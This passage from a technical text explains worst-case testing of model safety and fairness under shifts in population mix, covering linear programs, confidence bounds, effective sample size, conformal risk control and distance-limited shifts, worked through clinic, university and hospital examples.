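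Even an overall rate can be hard to maximise if the evaluator describes the shift by changes in log-odds instead of bounding the shares themselves. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use them in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. A rate that is linear in the shares is not linear in the log-odds, and Thams and colleagues note that the resulting search is NP-hard in general. They instead maximise a quadratic approximation of the rate, which is accurate for small shifts.

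### Attributes bounded separately

An evaluator may have one set of bounds for sex and another for age, but no bounds on how the two combine. Suppose 50% of a clinic's patients are women and 20% are old, and both figures are fixed. The software makes unsafe proposals for 20% of old women and 1% of everyone else. If sex and age are independent, old women are 10% of patients and the overall rate of unsafe proposals is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. If all the old patients are women, old women are 20% of patients and the rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.

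Testing the two attributes one at a time would not reveal this. In the independent population, the unsafe rate by sex is 4.8% for women and 1% for men, and the rate by age is 10.5% for old patients and 1% for the rest. Since the shares of women and of old patients are fixed, each test returns 2.9%. The test by sex fails because within-group stability does not hold when patients are grouped by sex alone. When all old patients are women, the proportion of women who are old rises from 20% to 40%, and the unsafe rate among women rises from 4.8% to 8.6%.

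The remedy, as with race and school type earlier, is to define T as the combination of the two attributes, which gives four groups, or cells. The unknowns are the shares of old women, old men, young women and young men. The shares for women must add up to 50% and those for old patients to 20%, all four must add up to 100%, and none can be negative. The overall rate is the sum of each cell's share times its unsafe rate. Since the rate and all the conditions are linear in the shares, the search is a linear program, which reliable software has been able to solve for decades. The method also works with ranges instead of fixed totals. If women could be 40% to 60% of patients and old people 10% to 30%, the worst case would be 30% old women and a rate of 6.7%.

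With m attributes that each have n values, the program has nᵐ unknowns, one per cell, but only about mn conditions, as *On the Complexity of Approximating Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2019) points out. Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 cells. Linear programs over joint distributions with fixed totals for each attribute are called multimarginal optimal transport problems. *Hardness results for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) explains that some of these programs can still be solved quickly when the cells' values follow a simple rule, but proves that others are NP-hard even to approximate.

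The joint distribution would not matter if old age added the same number of points to the unsafe rate of men and women. The overall rate would then depend only on the share of women and the share of old patients, and the evaluator could fill each attribute separately. The evaluator has to consider the worst joint distribution when a combination of attributes raises the unsafe rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, as with old women in the example.

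The worst joint distribution is also likely to look odd. *Faster Algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that some optimal solution has no more nonempty cells than the total number of categories, minus the number of attributes, plus one. With sex and age, this limit is 2 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, and the worst case above has no old men. With ten attributes of four values each, some worst case has at most 31 nonempty cells out of about a million. Few real populations have such gaps, so a failed test may show only that the bounds allow an unrealistic population.

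An evaluator who knows more about the proportions of the combinations can add that information as further bounds. If old women will be between 8% and 13% of patients, the worst rate in the example falls from 4.8% to 3.47%, and the program is still linear. With many cells, however, some may have no past records from which to estimate an unsafe rate.

### How the width of the bounds decides the verdict

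One objection to the test is that the bounds are arbitrary. The first clinic could hardly justify an upper limit of 25% rather than 22% for patients over 65. Yet with a tolerance of 4%, the software fails at 25%, where the worst rate is 4.15%, and passes at 22%, where it is 3.97%.

One reply is to describe the width of the bounds by a single number and report how wide they can be before the model fails. Let λ (lambda) be the fraction of the old population that people from any mix of groups may replace. Then q = (1 − λ)p + λr, where p is the old mix and r can be any mix at all. Group t's lower limit is (1 − λ)pₜ, and its upper limit is λ higher. After every group has received its lower limit, the remainder is exactly λ, and the worst group has room for all of it. The filling method therefore stops after one step, and the worst-case rate is

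(1 − λ) × old average + λ × highest group rate.

For the three age bands, this is 2.8% + λ × 7.2%. It reaches a 5% tolerance when λ = 2.2/7.2, or about 0.31, at a mix of about 42% A, 21% B and 37% C. If within-group stability holds, the clinic can report that the software stays within tolerance as long as new patients, whatever their ages, replace no more than 30% of the old population.

The crossing point distinguishes models with the same average. If a second program had unsafe rates of 2%, 3.5% and 5.5% in the three bands, its overall rate in the old population would also be 2.8%, but it would not reach 5% until λ was 0.81. A program whose highest group rate was 5% or less would not exceed the tolerance at any mix.

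This is an old formula in statistics. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, prove a version of it and trace the model to Peter Huber's 1964 work on data in which a small fraction of observations could come from anywhere. Statisticians call this model ε-contamination, with ε (epsilon) in the role of λ. Researchers in imprecise probability call the same sets of distributions "credal sets" and the worst-case average over such a set its "upper expectation". *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) shows that contamination is easy to compute with because the set has only one corner for each category, where that category receives the whole replaced fraction.

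Huber's model is much harsher than the group test if it applies to individuals, because the replaced fraction could then consist entirely of patients for whom the software proposes an unsafe dose. The highest rate in the formula would be 100% instead of 10%, and the overall rate would reach 5% at a contamination of 2.3% instead of 31%. The threshold is higher for the group test because within-group stability guarantees that even new patients over 65 get an unsafe proposal only 10% of the time.

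Several researchers argue for reporting the smallest shift that pushes a model's performance past a threshold, rather than whether the model passes under fixed bounds. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) call this measure stability in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. They argue that analysts find it easier to decide how much loss they can tolerate than how large a shift to expect. They compare this with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found credible because an unrecorded factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain it away. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also considers such measures more intuitive than worst-case risk, because nobody has to fix the size of the shift in advance. *The s-value* (2021) applies the idea to statistical estimates. It includes a version close to demographic shift,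 in which the distribution of chosen variables changes but the distribution of everything else given those variables stays the same.

The crossing point still depends on how the evaluator measures the size of a shift. Namkoong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. By that measure, the nearest mix at which the clinic's software reaches 5% is about 35% A, 31% B and 34% C. The λ calculation produces a mix with more patients from both A and C, because it shrinks A and B by the same proportion and assigns the whole replaced fraction to C.

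The same λ also applies to small and large groups. In their university experiments, Giguere and colleagues set bounds this way with a factor of 0.3, which let a racial group with 0.2% of the students reach 30.1%. They chose the factor for illustration and expect real users to set bounds from knowledge of the field. A clinic that has some of this knowledge can scale its own limits instead. If every limit moves the same fraction of the way from the old share to the stated limit, the worst overall rate rises linearly from 2.8% to 4.15%. It crosses 4% when the limits are 89% of the way out, and would reach 5% only if they were 63% further from the old shares than the clinic believes possible.

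Someone must still judge whether a shift of that size could happen. Past changes in the clinic's age mix and a small survey of the area it is about to serve would both help. Destercke and colleagues note that probability intervals can express confidence limits on the shares of several categories, even from a small sample. Bounds from a survey have a stated chance of missing the true mix, and the evaluator must add that chance to the test's own chance of error.

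## What a finite sample can show about the worst case

The clinic's worst-case rate of 4.15% was calculated as if its 1,000 records were the whole population. If they are a random sample of its patients, the figure is only an estimate. The software proposed unsafe doses for 10 of the 100 patients aged 65 and over, a result that could easily occur if the true rate for that age band were 8% or 14%. The evaluator therefore has to compare the tolerance with an upper confidence bound on the worst-case rate. That bound has to be computed without any records from the new population.

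### Reweighting the sample

The bound uses the same reweighting as the exact search in the previous section. The number of times a record from group t counts under a candidate mix q is its importance weight, which Giguere and colleagues write in full as

φ(t; q) = qₜ Pr(ξ | T = t) / [Pr(T = t | ξ) · Σᵤ qᵤ Pr(ξ | T = u)].

Dividing qₜ Pr(ξ | T = t) by the sum gives group t's share of the people who satisfy ξ under the new mix. Pr(T = t | ξ) is the group's share of such people under the old mix, so φ is the new share divided by the old one. For an overall rate, φ is qₜ/pₜ, as before.

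The average of φH in the old population equals the average of H in the new one. Under within-group stability, the new average is the sum of each group's old average times its new share. Giguere and colleagues multiply and divide each term by the group's old share, which turns the sum into the average of φH over the old population.

The sample now contains ordinary observations of φH, so the evaluator can use a textbook confidence bound. Giguere and colleagues use the one that comes from Student's t-test:

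U(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ; q)Hᵢ + t₁₋δ · s(q)/√N − τ.

The sum runs over the N sampled people whom ξ picks out. The first term is the weighted mean, which estimates the rate under mix q. The standard deviation of the weighted values is s(q), and dividing it by √N gives the mean's typical variation from sample to sample. The multiplier t₁₋δ comes from Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 in a large sample. Subtracting τ turns a bound on the rate into a bound on g.

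At the clinic's worst-case mix, the weighted mean is 4.15% and the standard deviation is 0.276, so the margin is 1.65 × 0.276/√1000, or about 1.4 percentage points. The upper bound on the rate is therefore 5.6%, and the software no longer passes with a 5% tolerance. Under the old mix, the bound would have been 3.7%. The margin is wider at the worst-case mix because each unsafe proposal to an elderly patient counts two and a half times, and the sample has only ten such proposals. If the rates stayed the same, the clinic would need about 2,900 records to pass.

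### Why the search needs no correction

U(q) is valid for one mix chosen in advance, but the evaluator computes it for every mix in Q and reports the largest value. Selecting one result from many usually invalidates a confidence bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), for example, considers an auditor who picks a threshold after seeing which one gives the best result. The auditor has to divide the permitted chance of error among all the thresholds (a Bonferroni correction), which loosens each bound.

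Giguere and colleagues need no such correction, because they search for the largest upper bound. The mix that the model will meet after deployment, q*, is unknown, but it is fixed and does not depend on which records entered the sample. For that one mix, U(q*) is therefore at least as large as the true g with probability at least 1 − δ. If q* is in Q, the largest bound over Q is at least U(q*), so it is also at least as large as the true g whenever U(q*) is.

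An unsafe model can pass only if the bound is at or below zero at every mix, including one where the true g is above zero. The chance of that error at that one mix is at most δ, and requiring the bound to be at or below zero at other mixes too can't increase it. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves the general result in one line. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to lower limits, in clinical trials whose outcomes can be ranked in several ways. To claim that a treatment helps under every planned ranking, it reports the smallest lower limit, with no correction for testing several rankings.

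The argument also works for the population's worst-case mix, because that mix depends only on the model and the true rates in each group, which are fixed before anyone draws a sample. With probability 1 − δ, the largest bound over Q is therefore at least as high as the highest true value of g in Q, and so it holds for every mix in Q at once. A clinic whose age mix changes from year to year within Q does not need a new test each year.

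The evaluator has to report the largest upper bound, which may not be at the mix with the largest estimate. Suppose a population might come almost entirely from group A, where 50 of 1,000 records are unsafe, or almost entirely from group B, where 2 of 50 are. The estimate is 5% for A and 4% for B, but the upper bound is about 6.1% for A and 8.7% for B. An evaluator with a 7% tolerance who computed the bound only for A would wrongly pass the model.

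A bound above zero does not prove that the model is unsafe. The clinic's software may well be within tolerance at every mix, but the evaluator has too few records to show it. To prove a violation, the evaluator needs a lower confidence bound above the tolerance. Here the search does require a correction, because the mix with the highest lower bound is the result most favourable to the claim of a violation. Choosing the mix before looking at the data would avoid the need for this correction.

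### The cost of a small group

A small group can greatly reduce the precision of an estimate. In Giguere and colleagues' experiments with Brazilian university data, one racial group could grow from 0.2% to 30.1% of students. At that upper limit, each of the group's records has a weight of about 150 in an overall rate. A sample of 10,000 contains about 20 students from this group, and those 20 determine nearly a third of the estimate.

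The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of unweighted records, drawn from the new population, that would give an equally precise mean. If every outcome has the same variance v and the weights wᵢ are unrelated to the outcomes, the weighted mean has variance v Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². A plain mean of m records has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

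In a sample of n records, group t has about npₜ of them, each with weight qₜ/pₜ. The weights add up to n and their squares to n Σₜ qₜ²/pₜ, so

m = n / Σₜ (qₜ²/pₜ).

When the small group reaches its upper limit, the other four must all be at their lower limits:

| Racial group | Old share p | New share q | Weight q/p | q²/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 87.1% | 61.0% | 0.70 | 0.427 |
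| 3 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 0.70 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 30.1% | 150.5 | 45.301 |

The last column adds up to 45.8, and 10,000/45.8 is about 220. If a model errs on 10% of the students in every group, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would typically be about 10.5% under the old mix and 13.5% under this one.

Survey researchers use the same formula, which they credit to Leslie Kish. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting unrepresentative samples, notes that the formula assumes weights and outcomes are uncorrelated. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that a number that ignores the outcome can be badly wrong, because the same weighted sample may be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another. In the university data, the formula gives 220 wherever the model's errors fall. If the model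 erred on 10% of group 5 and on nobody else, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 64 records. If it erred on 10% of everyone except group 5, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 15,000, which is more than the sample contains. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about the weights, but it can't replace the bound.

Adding records from the small group would help far more than enlarging the whole sample. Under within-group stability, the evaluator can sample each group separately and adjust the weights to match. Adding 500 students from group 5 to the original 10,000 would raise the effective sample size at this mix from about 220 to about 4,500. The university would struggle to find 500, though, because its whole dataset of 43,303 students has only about 90 people in that group.

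### When the bound can be too low

The t bound is exact only if the values follow a normal distribution, and in the university example they are far from normal. Almost all the weighted values are 0 or about 0.7, and a few are 150. Suppose again that the true error rate is 10% in every group. There is a 12% chance that the model makes no errors on the 20 students in group 5. The group then adds nothing to the mean or the standard deviation, and the bound is about 7.3%, which is below the true rate. The bound is therefore too low in about 12% of samples, when it should be too low in at most 5%.

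Giguere and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail on very small datasets. The relevant count here is the 20 students, not the full sample of 10,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same weakness in tests of language models. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to zero width, even though uncertainty remains.

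Bounds that avoid the approximation can be very wide. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the values lie within a known range. Thomas and colleagues used it alongside the t-test in their first Seldonian algorithms, and *SCOPE-RL* (2023), which describes software for evaluating decision-making systems from old records, lists it as a safer but looser alternative when the data are highly skewed. In the university example, weights of up to 150 make the range so large that the margin is 184 percentage points, which is useless for a rate that cannot exceed 100%.

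For an overall rate of yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator can do better by bounding each group's rate separately. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact probability of each possible error count in a sample of a given size. After 0 errors in 20 records, its 95% upper limit is 13.9%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) finds it the tightest of several bounds for yes-or-no outcomes, with Hoeffding's much looser. The evaluator computes one such limit for each of the five groups, allows each a 1% chance of being too low, and runs the filling procedure on the limits instead of the rates. All five limits hold with probability at least 95%, and the result then covers every mix. If 10% of the sampled students in each group have errors, this gives a bound of about 19%, compared with 13.5% from the t formula. The Bonferroni correction is for the five groups and doesn't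 grow with the number of mixes.

Bounding each group's error rate separately requires enough records in every group. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to certify, with 90% confidence, that a system's error rate was at most 10% for each of eight kinds of request to a digital assistant. It succeeded only for the kind with 167 records. The other seven had between 32 and 78 records each, and a Hoeffding bound needs about 120 for its margin alone to fall to 10%. A Clopper–Pearson bound could reach 10% with as few as 22 records, but only if the system made no errors on them.

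The weights can also be wrong, because an evaluator usually estimates the frequencies in φ from the same records, while Giguere and colleagues' proof treats them as known. This does little harm to an overall rate, because using the sample's own group shares simply multiplies each group's average by its new share. A conditional rate also requires an estimate of how common ξ is inside each group. If ξ means "female and below a grade point average of 3.0", perhaps five of the 20 students fit. Those five determine both the group's weight and its error rate, but the t formula ignores the uncertainty in the weight.

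Testing repeatedly on the same records undermines the confidence bound, just as training on them does. If a developer tests ten unsafe versions of a model on the same records with δ = 0.05 and deploys one that passes, the chance of deploying an unsafe model can be as high as 50%. Tightening the bounds on group shares after a failed test has a similar effect.

Finally, the optimiser has to find the largest bound. If g contains only one rate, the evaluator can check the result by computing U at every corner of Q. The standard deviation is a convex function of the weights, so the largest bound is always at a corner. With five groups, Q has few enough corners to list.

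### Gaps and ratios

A difference between men's and women's approval rates isn't defined for a single applicant, so the evaluator can't average it over records. Giguere and colleagues use an earlier method by Metevier and colleagues. It computes a confidence interval for each rate in the formula for g, then finds the highest value of g possible when every rate lies within its interval.

Suppose that under one regional mix, a lender's sample gives estimated approval rates of 30% for men (interval 27% to 33%) and 26% for women (interval 22% to 30%). The estimated gap is 4 points, but the intervals allow a gap as large as 33% − 22% = 11 points. The estimated ratio of 0.87 passes the 80% rule, but the intervals allow a ratio as low as 22/33 = 0.67, which fails. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each mix and keeps the worst result.

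If each interval has at most a 2.5% chance of missing its true rate, the chance that either misses is at most 5%, however the two errors are related. When both intervals contain their true rates, the true gap must lie within the range they allow, so that range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap.

The result is loose because it assumes that the men's rate is at the top of its interval and the women's at the bottom in the same sample, which is unlikely if the two errors are independent. With independent errors, margins of 3 and 4 points would combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the bound on the gap would be 9 points instead of 11. The bound gets looser as the formula includes more rates. Equalized odds uses four, so each interval can have only a 1.25% chance of missing the true rate, which makes it about 27% wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

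A demographic shift can increase the looseness. Giguere and colleagues give the example of two races, one with many more people of one sex and the other with equal numbers of each. Raising the first race's share can make the estimates for men and women move together, but the method doesn't account for that relationship. They suggest using it to make more efficient use of the same data. The looseness may also help explain why Shifty's failure rate stayed within the permitted limit in their simulations with known new proportions, despite the t approximation.

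### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also use held-out records to limit risk, but most of them control an average. They set a threshold, such as how confident a model must be before it answers, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expected loss is an average over both the next case and the random draw of the held-out records. Under the Seldonian guarantee, the risk exceeds its limit in at most a fraction δ of samples. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two guarantees in *Conformal Policy Control* and conclude that neither is always stronger.

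Suppose the limit on risk is 5%. If three samples in four lead to a risk of 4% and the fourth to 8%, the average risk is 5%, but the risk exceeds the limit for a quarter of samples. If 96% of samples lead to a risk of 5% and the rest to 50%, the Seldonian guarantee holds with δ = 0.05, although the average risk is 6.8%.

An evaluator with one set of records may care about the results for that set. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, point out that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration records and a 90% target, coverage falls below the target for nearly half of all possible sets.

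Prinster and colleagues start with a policy, or rule for choosing actions, known to be safe, and a newer one that performs better but may be unsafe. They cap how much more often the new policy may choose any action than the safe one does. They start with a cautious cap and raise it step by step, reweighting the safe policy's records each time, and stop before the weighted loss passes α. Their guarantee adds a term for how much the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced. Unlike the worst-case test, the method can make an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its actions.

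In conformal policy control, the agent can calculate the weights because it causes the shift itself, whereas a clinic can't calculate its future age mix this way. Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee depends on the distribution of cases the agent meets staying stable, and that a change may require recalibration.

Ordinary conformal methods have the same problem. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that they cover the right answer too rarely when harder groups become more common. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by setting thresholds on science questions split equally among easy, medium and hard, then raising the share of hard questions to half. A single threshold failed to control the risk for any of the three language models, while a separate threshold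 for each difficulty level controlled it for two.

Controlling every group's risk separately removes the need for bounds on the shares, but it is stricter than the worst-case test. With a 5% limit, the clinic would have to withhold some of the software's proposals for patients aged 65 and over, because the unsafe rate in that group is 10%. This would be true even if the clinic had enough records to show that the overall rate stays below 5% at every mix it expects.

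## Worst-case tests that allow other kinds of shift

Instead of bounding each group's share, an evaluator can limit the shift in other ways, for instance by setting a minimum size for the worst-off subpopulation or a maximum distance between the old and new populations. A model that passes under one limit can fail under another because each limit allows different populations.

### All subpopulations above a given size

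Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do without named groups. The evaluator chooses some attributes, Z, which can include continuous ones such as age in years, and a minimum size α (alpha). The search covers every subpopulation that Z can pick out and that makes up at least a fraction α of the old population. In symbols, the old distribution P of Z has to be a mixture

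P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q is the subpopulation and Q′ is everyone else. Since aQ is a part of P, no group can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as it was in P.

For a fixed list of groups, the size limit α caps each group's share at its old share divided by α. The clinic's three age bands have unsafe rates of 1%, 4% and 10% and old shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is 0.4, patients aged 65 and over can reach 25%, those aged 40 to 64 can reach 75%, and the youngest band has no effective limit. Filling from the highest rate down gives a worst-case unsafe rate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 4% = 5.5%, with no patients under 40. The clinic's own bounds had the same upper limit for the oldest band but required at least 45% of patients to be under 40, so they gave a lower worst case of 4.15%.

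The 5.5% is also the average rate among the worst-off 40% of the old patients, who are everyone aged 40 or over. In general, if μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with attributes Z, the worst case is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of people for whom it is highest. Li and colleagues compute it with a formula from finance, where analysts use it to measure the risk of large losses:

W = minimum over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }.

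Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η (eta) is a cutoff with a fraction α of people above it. At the clinic, a cutoff of 4% gives 4% + 0.1 × 6% / 0.4 = 5.5%.

An evaluator who does not want to choose α can report the threshold α*, the size above which every subpopulation stays within tolerance. A lower α* means a more robust model. With a 5% tolerance, the clinic's α* is 0.45. A subpopulation of that size could include all patients aged 40 or over and a few younger ones, with an unsafe rate of exactly 5%.

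With three age bands, the evaluator can estimate each band's rate directly. If Z includes exact age, weight and many other features, almost every patient has a unique combination, and one outcome per combination isn't enough to estimate a rate directly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from Z. They train it on some of the records and use it to choose the fraction α of the rest with the highest predicted losses, then repeat with different splits until every record has been held out once. They average the predicted losses of the chosen records and correct that average by the difference between actual and predicted losses. The result is close to the average actual loss of the chosen records. Because the second model is never trained on the records it chooses from, chance in a record's outcome can't affect whether that record is chosen.

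One experiment used records of 4,788 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. It compared four models that predict the dose, from linear regression to random forests, with Z set to every feature in the record. The linear model did about as well as the others even on the worst 5% of patients, and its simplicity is then a reason to prefer it. But the loss on the worst 5% was as much as six times the average.

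Another experiment compared the test's ranking of models with their performance after a real shift. Four classifiers that sort satellite photographs into 62 kinds of land use had accuracies of 59% to 61% on photographs taken up to 2013. On these photographs, a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, did best on the worst subpopulations, but another classifier had the lowest average loss. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based classifier was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others, and the classifier with the lowest average loss on the old photographs was the least accurate. All four did worst on the new images from Africa, where the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy was 38%, against 31% to 33% for the others. The test had therefore ranked the best model first without using any new photographs, although one comparison of four models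 is weak evidence that it usually would.

A test with a size limit can find a combination of attributes for which the model performs badly, even if no one thought to name that combination. But it gives little protection to a rare group that grows quickly. With α = 0.4, a group that makes up 0.2% of the population can reach only 0.5%, whereas the bounds in Giguere and colleagues' university experiments let such a group reach 30.1%. Covering that case would require an α of about 0.0066.

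### A change in one conditional distribution

A hospital can keep the same kinds of patients and still become a different setting for a model, for example because its doctors start ordering more blood tests. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a test for such changes. The evaluator holds the distribution of some variables fixed (here, demographics and disease status) and lets one other variable change given those (whether a doctor orders the test). The full distribution is a product of three factors,

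P(fixed) × P(changing | fixed) × P(rest | changing, fixed),

and only the middle factor may change. The evaluator also chooses a fraction of the sample to keep. The search looks for the part of that size with the highest expected loss, but it has to keep the same fraction of every kind of patient. If the fraction is 40%, it keeps 40% of the 70-year-old women with the disease and 40% of those without it.

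Bounds on age bands would miss this shift because the age mix stays the same, so the test would return the old population's rate. The evaluator could catch it by making T the combination of age, disease and test ordering, with a fixed total for each pair of age and disease. The search would then be a linear program, and the filling method would solve it separately within each pair. Subbaswamy and colleagues extend the idea to continuous variables by training models to estimate the expected loss and the cutoff for each kind of patient.

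They applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, with 10,000 patients set aside for the evaluation. Doctors there ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients and a similar rate of sepsis. When the worst-case subsample contained 39% of Hospital A's records, its ordering rate was also 23%, so the model's accuracy on that subsample served as a forecast of the lowest accuracy to expect at Hospital B. The model was less accurate at B than at A by about as much as forecast, and the result fell well within the 95% confidence interval.

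This is unusually direct evidence for a worst-case test, because the second hospital was real. Choosing the 39% subsample did require one fact about Hospital B, its ordering rate. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would have been 97.9% accurate.

As the subsamples got smaller and the model performed worse on them, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test weakened. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, and they suggested that reviewers could put such findings on a warning label. They added that one dataset cannot support every comparison. For example, emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

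Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cutoff η separately without properly correcting for errors in it, and that the proof is wrong. Even if they are right, the practical effect is probably small, because a small error in the cutoff barely changes the result. In the formula for W, raising η slightly adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, provided that a fraction α of people lies above the cutoff. The same cancellation happens within each kind of patient in the sepsis test.

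### Shifts described by a few parameters

Thams and colleagues object instead that the fraction is hard to choose and that a small one can correspond to an absurd hospital. In their laboratory-test example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. If the evaluator sets the fraction at 20%, the healthy part of the subsample can consist entirely of tested patients and the sick part entirely of untested ones. The worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

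They instead describe the shift by changes in log-odds. One parameter, δ₀, changes the log-odds of a test for every patient, and another, δ₁, adds a change for sick patients only. The log-odds start at −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones. If δ₁ is zero and δ₀ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, doctors test between 5% and 73% of healthy patients and between 27% and 95% of sick ones, but at every value of δ₀ they test the sick more often than the healthy. In the simulation, a fall in testing worsened the model's performance more than a rise did. An evaluator who thinks doctors might also become less selective can let δ₁ vary within a narrow range.

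With two parameters, the evaluator could try many values. For larger problems, Thams and colleagues use the quadratic approximation described earlier. In their 2022 experiment, they applied it to a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The faces had attributes such as baldness and lipstick, whose probabilities depended on other attributes. The log-odds of these probabilities could be changed through 31 parameters. The square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 2, which allows, for example, a single change of 2 or 31 changes of about 0.36 each.

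Across 100 simulated validation sets, the worst shifts that the approximation found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical run, baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. When Thams and colleagues quadrupled the limit to 8, the average drop in accuracy grew to 23%.

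Thams and colleagues also ran a direct search that reweighted the records for each candidate shift. Under the worst shift it found, the estimated accuracy was 82.1%, but the true accuracy was 88.9%. They suspect that the search moved towards shifts for which the estimate was very noisy, so that chance errors with large weights looked like a weakness of the model. Such a search can overestimate the loss of accuracy and also miss the shift that lowers accuracy most.

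With parameters, an evaluator can test many small changes at once, none of which would exceed a bound on one attribute's share. The test misses any change that the evaluator left out. In the face experiment, for example, a new camera might change the images without changing their attributes. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can then create false confidence.

### Proportions within a statistical distance

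*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* goes back to proportions but limits all of them with one number. It divides people into cells by group and true outcome, and measures the change in the cells' shares by the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = 1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the old shares p and the new shares q are the same, and 1 when no cell has people in both populations. The evaluator sets a maximum distance, ρ (rho). The paper's "sensitive shifting" version assumes within-group stability for these cells.

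The allowed populations must also have the same outcome rates in every group. The paper requires this because a model can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds exactly in such a population, so any remaining loss is due to the model. The condition also simplifies the search. The share of each combination of group and outcome is then the group's share multiplied by the outcome's share, so a problem with two groups and two outcomes has only four unknowns and is convex.

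The drawback is that the old population may be outside the set. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are men and half are women, and 70% of the men and 50% of the women would repay. The nearest population with equal repayment rates is about 0.073 away. If ρ is 0.05, no population qualifies and the method gives no certificate. If ρ is 0.1, the certificate covers some populations in which men and women repay equally often, but not the lender's current one.

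The 2022 experiments used a small neural network and six datasets, including census, criminal-justice and law-school records. The researchers generated 30,000 random populations that met the conditions and compared the network's loss on each with the certificate. The highest losses came close to it. This mainly confirms that the computation works, since the paper proves that the certificate is exact when the loss in each cell is known. The researchers built all these populations by resampling the original data, so the results don't show how often a real population would meet the conditions.

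Because outcomes help define the cells, the method covers changes in outcome rates that bounds on race or sex alone would miss. But it excludes every population whose groups have different outcome rates, which is probably true of most real populations. An evaluator can also limit the difference between two groups' shares, which amounts to ordinary bounds on each group. In the paper, stricter limits gave lower certified losses.

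A distance limit can also be used without the condition on outcome rates, and it then affects rare groups differently than the other limits do. Each limit below is just wide enough for patients aged 65 and over to grow from 10% to 25% of the clinic's population.

| Limit on the shift | Worst unsafe rate at the clinic | Largest share for a group that had 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No share above its old value divided by 0.4 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
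| Hellinger distance of at most 0.1425 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| At most one sixth of the population replaced | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Of the three limits, the one that produces the highest unsafe rate at the clinic also lets a rare group grow the least. None of them is the strictest for every model.

### Changes in people's features

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which people's features change but the proportions do not. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least average effort needed to turn one population into another by changing people's features. The audit treats changing anyone's group or true outcome as taking infinite effort, so the share of each combination of group and outcome stays fixed.

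The audit is informative for measures that bounds on proportions don't affect, such as the gap in acceptance rates between races, because a rise in one race's exam scores can widen that gap.

The computation starts with each person's distance from the model's decision boundary, which is the smallest change in features that would flip the prediction. It then flips the predictions that widen the gap most per unit of effort until the allowed effort runs out. This is much like the filling method, with effort in place of population share.

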